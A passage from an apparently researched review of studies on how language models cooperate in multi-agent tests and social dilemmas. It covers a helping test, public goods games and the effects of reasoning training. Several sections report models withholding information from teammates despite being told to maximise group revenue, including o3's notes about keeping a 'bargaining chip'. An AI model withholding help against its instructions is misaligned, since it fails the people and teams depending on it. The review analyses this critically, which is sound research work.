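| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

The most surprising result is that o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, an older and weaker model from the same company. This doesn't look like a fluke, because o3-mini also completed more tasks in runs of 10 rounds (54.8 to 15.2), in runs of 30 rounds (154.6 to 80.0) and in teams of 20 agents (187.0 to 73.4).

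The middle of the ranking is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the ceiling in 10 rounds and 68% in 30 rounds, so its 46% in 20 rounds may reflect a few bad runs. Its 20-round average also differs between the main results (93.5 ± 8.7 tasks) and an appendix (84.4 ± 31.4 tasks).

As a share of the ceiling for each team size, completed tasks fell much more in larger teams for Claude Sonnet 4 (65% to 51%) and DeepSeek-R1 (46% to 20%) than for o3-mini (50% to 47%), while o3 rose from 17% to 18%. Yadav and colleagues report a much larger drop for o3-mini, from 95.4% to 46.8% of ready tasks submitted, but their 20-agent figures all equal total tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure.

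### Does general capability really fail to predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the correlation of 0.16 between Arena Elo and output has a p-value of 0.71. This means that if the two were unrelated, samples of eight models would show a correlation at least this far from zero 71% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that they are unrelated.

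A confidence interval is more informative. The range given earlier comes from the standard method, which converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.161

standard error = 1 / √(8 − 3) = 0.447

The 95% interval for z is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038, which converts to −0.61 to 0.78 for r. That range includes both a positive correlation strong enough to make Elo a good guide to which team gets more done and a negative one strong enough that a buyer would do better to pick the model with the lower rating.

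A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.7 about half the time. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Even the wide interval is somewhat too narrow, because it treats the eight models as independent, although four come from OpenAI and two from Google.

The cases where a stronger model cooperates worse are stronger evidence than the correlation. One reliable case, such as o3 doing worse than o3-mini, is enough to refute the idea that stronger models always cooperate better. But a predictor can have exceptions and still be useful. Arena Elo is also only one solo score, and a test of planning or tool use might have ranked the eight models differently.

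We can't learn much about size from the study either. It includes two pairs of models that share a product line but differ in tier. Gemini-2.5-Pro did far better than Gemini-2.5-Flash, as we would expect if size helped, but o3 did far worse than o3-mini.

The effect of reasoning training is hard to judge because nearly all the models reason. GPT-4.1-mini is the only one without a reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4 has one, but it is off unless a developer turns it on. If it was off here, the two models running without reasoning came second and last, which isn't clear evidence about whether reasoning helps.

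### Withholding or incompetence?

To find out which of the two lowered each model's score, Yadav and colleagues ran the automated versions of the test described earlier, in which software either makes all the requests or answers them all. The table shows each model's share of the ceiling.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
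| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 fail in nearly opposite ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash sends what others ask for but is bad at asking and submitting. o3 can ask and submit almost perfectly, but its team barely functions when o3 has to supply the replies. Both would simply look weak if judged by a single team score.

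Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they withhold information, and that technical limitations cannot explain the shortfall. The second conclusion is too strong. When software made the requests, agents still had to submit their own tasks, and these three models often didn't. o3 submitted 42.6% of its ready tasks, o3-mini 60.7% and GPT-5-mini 70.5%, compared with 96.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

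Automating the replies prevents withholding, but it also relieves each agent of reading and answering its colleagues' requests. The high scores in the last column show that o3 can request and submit when it has little else to do, but not that it could do so while also answering nine colleagues.

### Why did o3-mini get worse when software made the requests?

When software sent every request automatically, five of the eight models improved, but o3-mini's output fell from 102.8 tasks to 35.0. Automating requests leaves a model less to do, so it shouldn't hurt a cooperative one, and o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated.

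Results in the appendices account for part of the drop. When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them, somewhat less than before, and left about four in ten ready tasks unsubmitted. But only about 58 tasks became ready (35.0 ÷ 0.607), so o3-mini would have finished far fewer than before even if it had submitted them all.

The lower response rate doesn't obviously explain the rest. The software repeats its requests every round, so if agents ignored about a quarter of them at random, a task would take roughly three rounds instead of two, and output would be about two-thirds of the ceiling. Observed output was much lower, at 17.2%. Perhaps the refusals were not random. Each agent has only two task slots, so if a colleague never sends one particular piece, half of the waiting agent's capacity can stay blocked for the rest of the run.

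The response rate is also unreliable. When software answered every request, the recorded rate was only 74.0% for GPT-5-mini and 73.4% for DeepSeek-R1, probably because agents ask several holders for the same piece and the software ignores duplicate transfers. A second table in the appendices gives o3-mini's normal response rate as 70.5%, not 94.6%, although the task counts and margins are identical. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini was slightly more responsive with automated requests, and withholding is a poor explanation for its collapse.

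GPT-5-mini shows a similar pattern. When software made the requests, it answered 65.0% of them, up from 45.4%, but completed half as many tasks. Something about the automated requests seems to have disrupted both models' work, but the published figures don't show what. In a plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Yadav and colleagues write that many models "refused" to help. That describes o3 reasonably well, but the evidence that o3-mini refused is weak.

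### What the agents wrote about their plans

On every turn, each agent had to write its strategy in a "private thoughts" field. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases that suggest deliberate withholding, such as "bargaining chip" or "secure what I need first". They left out ambiguous phrases like "wait for response".

o3 used such language in 39.3% of its entries, GPT-5-mini in 8.1% and DeepSeek-R1 in 2.7%. No other model exceeded 0.3%. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Gemini-2.5-Pro, in contrast, wrote of answering other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

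This is good evidence that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation. It fits o3's low output when software made the requests, and it makes simple oversight less likely to be the whole explanation. The same analysis suggests that o3-mini was not negotiating. Only 0.1% of its entries contained withholding language, even though the automation experiment had grouped it with o3.

The quotation from o3 also raises the possibility that it didn't understand that helping was free. Agents keep a copy of any piece they send, so o3 didn't need to hold anything back to "retain" it. The published prompt instructs agents to "transfer" information and doesn't state that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could discover this by checking its list of pieces after sending one, but o3 may not have realized it. If so, some of its withholding came from misunderstanding the rules. Other models shared freely under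 the same prompt, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

The prompt contains some financial framing, since it places the agents in a company, describes their goal as revenue and shows a board with every agent's earnings in dollars. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless described the environment as having no such framing, and found it striking that o3 and GPT-5-mini used the language of trade there. The prompt also repeats each agent's earlier private thoughts and messages, so an agent that has written about leverage sees the idea again in later prompts. The thousand or so entries per model are therefore not independent observations.

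The entries are also part of the model's answer, not the hidden reasoning that a model like o3 produces before it answers. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may be rationalisations of a choice made in some other way. The search for set phrases can also misclassify entries, since it would count an agent that plans to "leverage" its information to help a colleague as withholding.

The main results come from 40 runs, but the analysis of private thoughts uses 45, in which o3-mini averaged 27.2 tasks per run, fewer than o3's 34.4. o3-mini did much better than o3 in every other comparison without automation, so it probably still ranks above o3, but the private thoughts analysed for o3-mini may come from runs that went unusually badly.

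### Instructions, bonuses and hidden rankings

Yadav and colleagues then tried three simple remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they were ready. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the board showing each agent's earnings, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier private thoughts. The table shows tasks completed.

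| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
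| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus had its largest effect on o3, which nearly tripled its output. This supports the view that o3 could have helped without the bonus but didn't. But it doesn't prove that o3 was acting selfishly, because a payment for sharing also adds to the group's revenue. Only part of the gain came from more sharing. The share of ready tasks that o3 submitted also rose, from 44.6% to 77.4%, and this contributed about as much to the gain as the increase in the number of tasks that became ready.

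Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that withhold. The results fit this only loosely. GPT-5-mini gained the most from the protocol, doubling its output, even though it was classified as a withholding model in the automation experiment. The protocol raised the output of Gemini-2.5-Flash, the clearest case of a willing but incompetent model, by only 13 tasks. The protocol may have helped GPT-5-mini by spelling out that "cooperate" meant answering every request. Gemini-2.5-Flash may have already interpreted the task correctly but carried it out badly.

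Hiding the rankings had mixed effects. o3-mini gained 30 tasks, more than chance variation between runs would easily produce. GPT-4.1-mini gained 13 tasks, a 114% increase because it started very low. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. Because this remedy removed three things at once, we can't conclude that competition over earnings held o3-mini back.

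With the protocol, DeepSeek-R1 rose from fourth place to a virtual tie with Gemini-2.5-Pro, although its size, training and solo scores hadn't changed. A correlation between Elo and output in this test therefore depends partly on the prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the exception, since it did well under all four conditions.

### Why o3 does well in mazes and badly here

o3 had one of the best scores in the maze study, and here only GPT-4.1-mini did worse. Six models have exact scores in both studies. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 6, using the maze results of Davidson and colleagues for pairs of copies.

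| Model | Maze | Helping, replies automated | Helping, nothing automated | Helping, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The models rank in almost the same order on the maze as they do on the helping test when replies are automated, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The maze ranking's correlation is only 0.14 with the ordinary helping test and −0.49 with the version where requests are automated. Six models are too few to establish any of these numbers, and a grading problem lowered Claude Sonnet 4's maze score. But the pattern makes sense, because the maze and the version with automated replies both reward a model for getting what it needs and finishing its own work. Neither tests whether a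 model will answer a colleague when doing so doesn't help with its own task.

Other differences between the two tests could also matter. In the maze test, two agents talk freely, while the helping test has ten agents, a rigid reply format and a public board of earnings. Running o3 in a two-agent version of the helping test would show whether it responds to the lack of a personal benefit or to the size and framing of the group.

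A single ranking of cooperative ability would hide this difference. o3 is a strong choice for two agents solving one shared problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse in the maze, but it would have been the better choice for a team in which each member has its own work and depends on the others to answer requests.

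## Does reasoning training make models less cooperative when interests conflict?

In the helping test, o3 withheld information even though sharing it would not have reduced its own payoff. In a social dilemma, helping others does reduce a model's own payoff, and a model that reasons for longer might be more likely to notice this. Consistent with this, reasoning models cooperated much less than ordinary ones in two studies from 2025. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and later experiments had more mixed results.

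### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a group project. The project doubles the points and splits them equally among all four players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, while the group gains 100.

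When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado made it write out a fixed number of reasoning steps before answering. With five or six steps, its cooperation rate dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they asked the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which lowered cooperation by 58%. This is weaker evidence because a request to answer again can imply that the first answer was wrong.

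GPT-4o planned its own reasoning steps. In one trial, these were to clarify the objective, analyse each choice, compare the outcomes, and finally allow for uncertainty and protect its own interest. Nobody had asked for the last step. The prompt explained the payoffs and described everything else, including which strategies were preferable, as uncertain.

Li and Shirado next compared four ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts from the same companies, running each game 100 times. In the dictator game, a model decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner who has none.

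| Ordinary → reasoning | Points given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. Only the last row compares a model with itself, and its cooperation in the two dilemmas fell by just four and six percentage points. Each of the other rows compares two separate models from the same company, so anything that changed between them could explain the drop. Models can also defect without reasoning first, as DeepSeek-V3 did almost every time.

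The other three games tested whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In one, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a player who had taken points from a passive third party. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in two of the three games. Reasoning therefore had a much less consistent effect on punishment than on giving.

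Finally, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to count the gain over every player keeping all their points, which could be at most 4,000 (four players × ten rounds × 100 points). If so, the all-GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the all-o1 groups about 19%.

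In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. But each additional copy of o1 lowered the group's total. With two copies of each model, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 somewhat more, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. A single o1 in a group of GPT-4o agents would earn more than another GPT-4o in its place, but someone choosing all four players would do far better with GPT-4o.

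### Seven agents and a common pot

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy joins one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to give to that group's common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.

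One of the groups allows sanctions. After seeing what everyone gave, its members can spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Rewards and punishments each cost the sender one token, but a reward gives the recipient one token while a punishment takes away three.

If all seven agents join the same group and nobody uses sanctions, an agent's payoff for the round is

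payoff = (20 − own gift) + 1.6 × (sum of all seven gifts) / 7 + 20

The final 20 is the unspent allowance. Each token given returns 1.6 / 7 = 0.23 tokens to the giver, who therefore loses 0.77. The other six agents also receive 0.23 each, so the group turns every token given into 1.6. Three cases show the dilemma:

| What the agents do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| All seven give 20 | 0 + 32 + 20 = 52 each |
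| Nobody gives | 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 each |
| Six give 20 and one gives nothing | 67.4 for the free-rider, 47.4 for each giver |

An agent in a group with others earns more by giving less, yet everyone gets 12 tokens more when all give fully than when nobody gives. The temptation to give less depends on group size. In a group of two, each token given returns 0.80 to the giver, while an agent alone in its group makes a profit of 0.60 on every token it gives.

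The next table shows average gifts and earnings per round. Free-riding here is the share of decisions in which an agent gave five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens given (of 20) | Free-riding | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
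| o3-mini, high (one run) | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model gave more than every reasoning model. However, o3-mini gave more as its reasoning setting rose from low to high, which goes against the paper's title. This is the study's only comparison that changes the amount of reasoning within one model, but it is not strong evidence because the high setting had only one run, in which agents alternated between giving a lot and giving almost nothing.

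Giving more also didn't guarantee earning more. o3-mini on high gave the most of the reasoning models, but its group earned the least of all nine, an average of 37.0 tokens per agent each round. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6 × the average gift, so its agents would have earned 40 tokens by giving nothing and 47.5 with the gifts they made. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the missing 10.5 tokens correspond to between two and three punishments per agent in every round.

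The agents also had to explain their decisions. A Llama agent wrote that giving everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Giving everything does maximize the project's earnings, but the agent gets back only 0.23 from the pot for each token it gives. Rewards from the other agents could have made up some of the difference. An o1-mini agent in a group without sanctions explained correctly that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". So some of the ordinary models' generosity may have come from misunderstanding the payoffs, and better reasoning would remove that kind of cooperation without making a model more selfish.

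Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked these results by varying the game for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run for each variation. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which reduces the loss from giving, o1-mini's average gift fell to 1.4 tokens. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. Llama gave over 85% of its tokens in every variation. The large difference between the two models is therefore robust, but the models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning.

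### Newer models defect without reasoning too

*CoopEval* (ICML 2026) tested newer models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma; a three-player public goods game; the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other's price; and a trust game, in which one player invests and the other can share the returns or keep them. Tewolde and colleagues first ran each game for a single round.

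Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though it contributed just about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Neither size nor reasoning made a visible difference among the newer models.

Gemini 3 Flash defected whether reasoning was on or off, so a model can defect without reasoning first. But this comparison can't show that reasoning has no effect, because the model already defected nearly every time without it and had little room to cooperate less.

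GPT-4o's cooperation may not have reflected goodwill. The models submitted a probability for each action, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out that defecting was better but still chose a random mix of actions to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also asked it to think step by step, and it cooperated about half the time. That rate falls between the 96% Li and Shirado found for GPT-4o without reasoning steps and the 33% they found with 15 steps, although the games and prompts differ.

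A larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. It includes comparisons of the same model with and without thinking in which cooperation had room to fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. Kumar and colleagues also found that, across 41 open-weight models, thinking variants were no less cooperative than ordinary ones.

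Turning reasoning on or off in the same model changes cooperation in these dilemmas by zero to six percentage points. The drops of 76 to 98 points that Li and Shirado found come from comparing separately trained models. This suggests that something in the training of o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mattered more than reasoning before answering. GPT-4o is the exception, since its cooperation fell sharply when Li and Shirado changed only the prompt.

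Turning reasoning off does not undo reasoning training, however. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even ordinary models now defect because companies train them on reasoning written by earlier models. The evidence from DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on a reasoning model's outputs, is mixed. It cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but gave 14 of 20 tokens in the seven-agent game. A proper test would compare one model's cooperation before and after adding only reasoning training.

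Trends across model generations don't show whether reasoning makes models less cooperative either, because OpenAI and Google both added reasoning and their trends differ. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than size, reasoning or generation does. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing the developer helps little when choosing among them.

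### The same model can look generous or selfish

Some models behave so differently from one study to another that a single cooperation rate means little. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in only 8.3% of Affonso's cooperation games. The lower rate is unexpected because Affonso's games were repeated, and repetition should make cooperation more attractive by letting a partner punish defection later.

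The wording may explain part of the difference in results. Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving 100 points to a partner, which sounds generous. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and listed the points for each combination of choices. Tewolde and colleagues also used neutral labels. A model might have learned that giving is good without recognising option J as giving. The opponents also differed, as Affonso's models often faced partners that defected.

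Llama-3.3-70B is just as inconsistent. It was the most generous model in the seven-agent game. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, and Llama cooperated in 100% of its prisoner's dilemmas with reasoning off. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected, whereas a sensible player would cooperate more after cooperation.

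*The Memory Curse* also shows that the number of past rounds a model sees can affect cooperation more than reasoning. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Anyone comparing a reasoning model from one study with an ordinary model from another could therefore mistake a difference in prompt wording, opponents or visible past rounds for an effect of reasoning.

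### What happens when cooperation pays

If reasoning models defect because they calculate their own payoffs, they should cooperate once the rules make cooperation the better choice. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by adding contracts or mediators to the same four dilemmas. The models proposed and voted on the terms.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points:

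| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Cooperation no longer requires trust or generosity.

A mediator can choose on behalf of any player who delegates to it, and everyone knows its plan in advance. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses to delegate then faces a defector and gets at most 1 point, compared with 2 if both delegate.

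Tewolde and colleagues measured the models' average payoff across all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | All six | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Repeated rounds, same partner | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
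| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

A model can score above 1 because contracts move points from one player to another, and below 0 because others can exploit it. The newer models that had almost never cooperated in single-round games achieved most of the possible gain with contracts and mediators. Their explanations still focused on their own points, so they cooperated to earn more.

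GPT-4o, which had seemed the most cooperative in single rounds, did worst under both rules. It and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. Here a weaker model lowers the group's result because it doesn't follow the incentives. Reasoning again makes little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Strong models didn't always earn much, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56 under contracts because it was sometimes too generous to models that then defected.

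Knowing a partner's past behaviour helped much less when partners changed every round. In those games the group achieved only 23% to 32% of the possible gain, and showing the models more about their partners' earlier opponents made the result slightly worse. Agents that rarely meet again may therefore need enforceable rules more than good records of past behaviour.

There is other evidence that older models didn't always understand the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. In the harmony game, the newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older ones did not.

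An older model that defects when cooperation is clearly in its interest is playing the game incorrectly, and the same error could make it cooperate in a dilemma. De Melo and colleagues call the two groups reasoning and non-reasoning models, but acknowledge that the groups also differ in size, training data and safety training. Their results therefore show a change between generations of models, which reasoning may or may not have caused.

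Newer models also differ in how long their cooperation lasts. In Affonso's ten-round games, where players knew which round was last, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. The two models would look fairly similar if tested over only the first nine rounds.

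### Where larger and stronger models cooperate more

Stronger models have long done better in games that reward foresight. The best-known example is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five copies of one model share a resource such as a fishery. Each month they privately decide how much to take, and what they leave grows back at a fixed rate. If they take too much, the resource collapses.

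*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simplified version without conversation, in which agents can collect more in total by taking less each round. The pool holds at most 100 units and starts full in this example. Whatever remains after the harvest doubles, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 units each, 50 remain and the pool returns to 100. Over 12 rounds, each agent gets at least 120 units. If each takes 20 in the first round, the pool is empty and each ends up with 20.

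An agent that cares only about its own long-run harvest therefore has good reason to hold back, as long as enough of the others do too. In 2024, most models still failed to sustain the resource. The best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs, and smaller models usually exhausted the resource quickly. Piatti and colleagues found that the agents did better when told what would happen if everyone took the same amount. This suggests that many had failed to work out the consequences, a problem that reasoning should help with.

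Later work partly supports this. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a version of GovSim could write their own rules as short programs and vote on them. They often drafted rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Extended reasoning and a starting reserve of resources for the group each reduced this failure but didn't eliminate it.

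A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, reports a similar pattern for size. In a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, larger models consistently defected less than smaller ones in the same series. The tournament included over 100 models and about 10,000 games, or roughly 200 per model. The post gives no defection rates and doesn't show the prompt, so we can't tell how large the effect was or what goal, if any, the models were given.

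The tournament also ranked models by a rating based on wins and draws. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can outscore an opponent only by defecting against cooperation more often than the opponent does. Two players who always cooperate draw, even though both earn many points. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while cooperating a lot, often by persuading its opponents to settle for a draw. The correlation between defecting and winning was below 0.5.

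Affonso's results also show larger models cooperating more in some product lines. GPT-4.1 mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 nano (38.5% vs. 15.1%), and GPT-5 mini more than GPT-5 nano (6.3% vs. 1.5%). Anthropic's larger models cooperated around 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they faced different opponents. Haiku played against other models as well as simple scripted strategies, while the larger models played only against the scripts, with one trial per combination.

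How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. Its average cooperation rate would fall sharply against opponents that defected more often, even if its strategy stayed the same. The comparisons between OpenAI's mini and nano models are more reliable because those models all faced the same set of opponents.

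Single-round games show no such benefit from size among newer models, as the larger and smaller ones in *CoopEval* defected alike. Size and reasoning seem most likely to help when an agent has to recognize that restraint serves its own long-term interest. They help much less, and may hurt, when cooperating simply leaves the agent worse off.

### When is defection obedience?

The studies gave the models quite different instructions, so the same choice can be correct in one and a failure in another.

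| Study | Instruction about the goal | What defection or withholding means |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | None | The model's own assumption about the goal |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None, but agents should find "the best strategy" | The same, with some pressure towards earning points |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own total points | Obedience in a single round |
| *Theory of Scene* | Maximise own harvest over the long run | Often a failure, if it destroys the resource |
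| Yadav and colleagues | Maximise the group's revenue | A failure to follow the instruction |

Models follow the instruction when they defect in *CoopEval*'s single rounds, but they go against it when they don't delegate to a well-designed mediator, because that loses them points.

Without a stated goal, a model has to assume one. o1 and o1-mini mostly acted as if they should maximise their own earnings, while GPT-4o and Llama acted as if the group mattered or as if giving would pay off. Neither approach violated instructions. Users who leave the goal unstated can therefore get different behaviour from different models.

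Although the seven-agent game set agents no goal, the information it gave them could also have encouraged them to compete. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed agents their cumulative payoff, and the published example of an agent's history includes its rank. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini free-rode less, which suggests that such cues matter.

Comparing studies gives only a rough idea of how much the stated goal matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where the published example prompt states no goal. It almost never cooperated in *CoopEval*'s single rounds, where its stated goal was to maximise its own points. But when *CoopEval* repeated the prisoner's dilemma with the same goal, the model averaged 1.81 of the 2 points that full cooperation would bring, so much of the difference seems to come from repetition.

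A direct test would have the same model play the same game with no stated goal, with instructions to earn points for itself, and with instructions to raise the group's total. Affonso planned to compare different goals but didn't do so at scale. If reasoning models defected when told to earn points for themselves and cooperated when told to help the group, a clear instruction would solve most of the problem for teams with a shared goal. However, o3 withheld information in the helping test despite such an instruction, which gives reason to doubt that instructions would be enough.

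## Does a model that scores well alone add more to a mixed team?

Most of the teams described so far consisted of copies of one model. Many working systems combine different models, and their builders want to know which model would improve the team most. Feng and colleagues tested whether solo scores predict this and found almost no relationship. A strong model can appear to add nothing to a team that already includes a similar one, so the result is easy to misread. When two different models have to talk to solve a problem, a stronger partner usually helps, though how much depends on the other model and on which one speaks first.

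### How to credit one member of a team

In an invented example, models A and B solve the same 80 of 100 problems. Model C solves only 30, but ten of those are problems A and B both miss. If a router, a program that sends each problem to one model, always picks a model that can solve the problem when there is one, the full team solves 90.

If A is removed, the team still solves 90 problems, because B can solve every problem A can. The same is true if B is removed. If C is removed, the team solves 80. The marginal contribution is therefore ten problems for C and zero for each of the two strong models.

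The Shapley value instead averages what a model adds over every order in which the team could form:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

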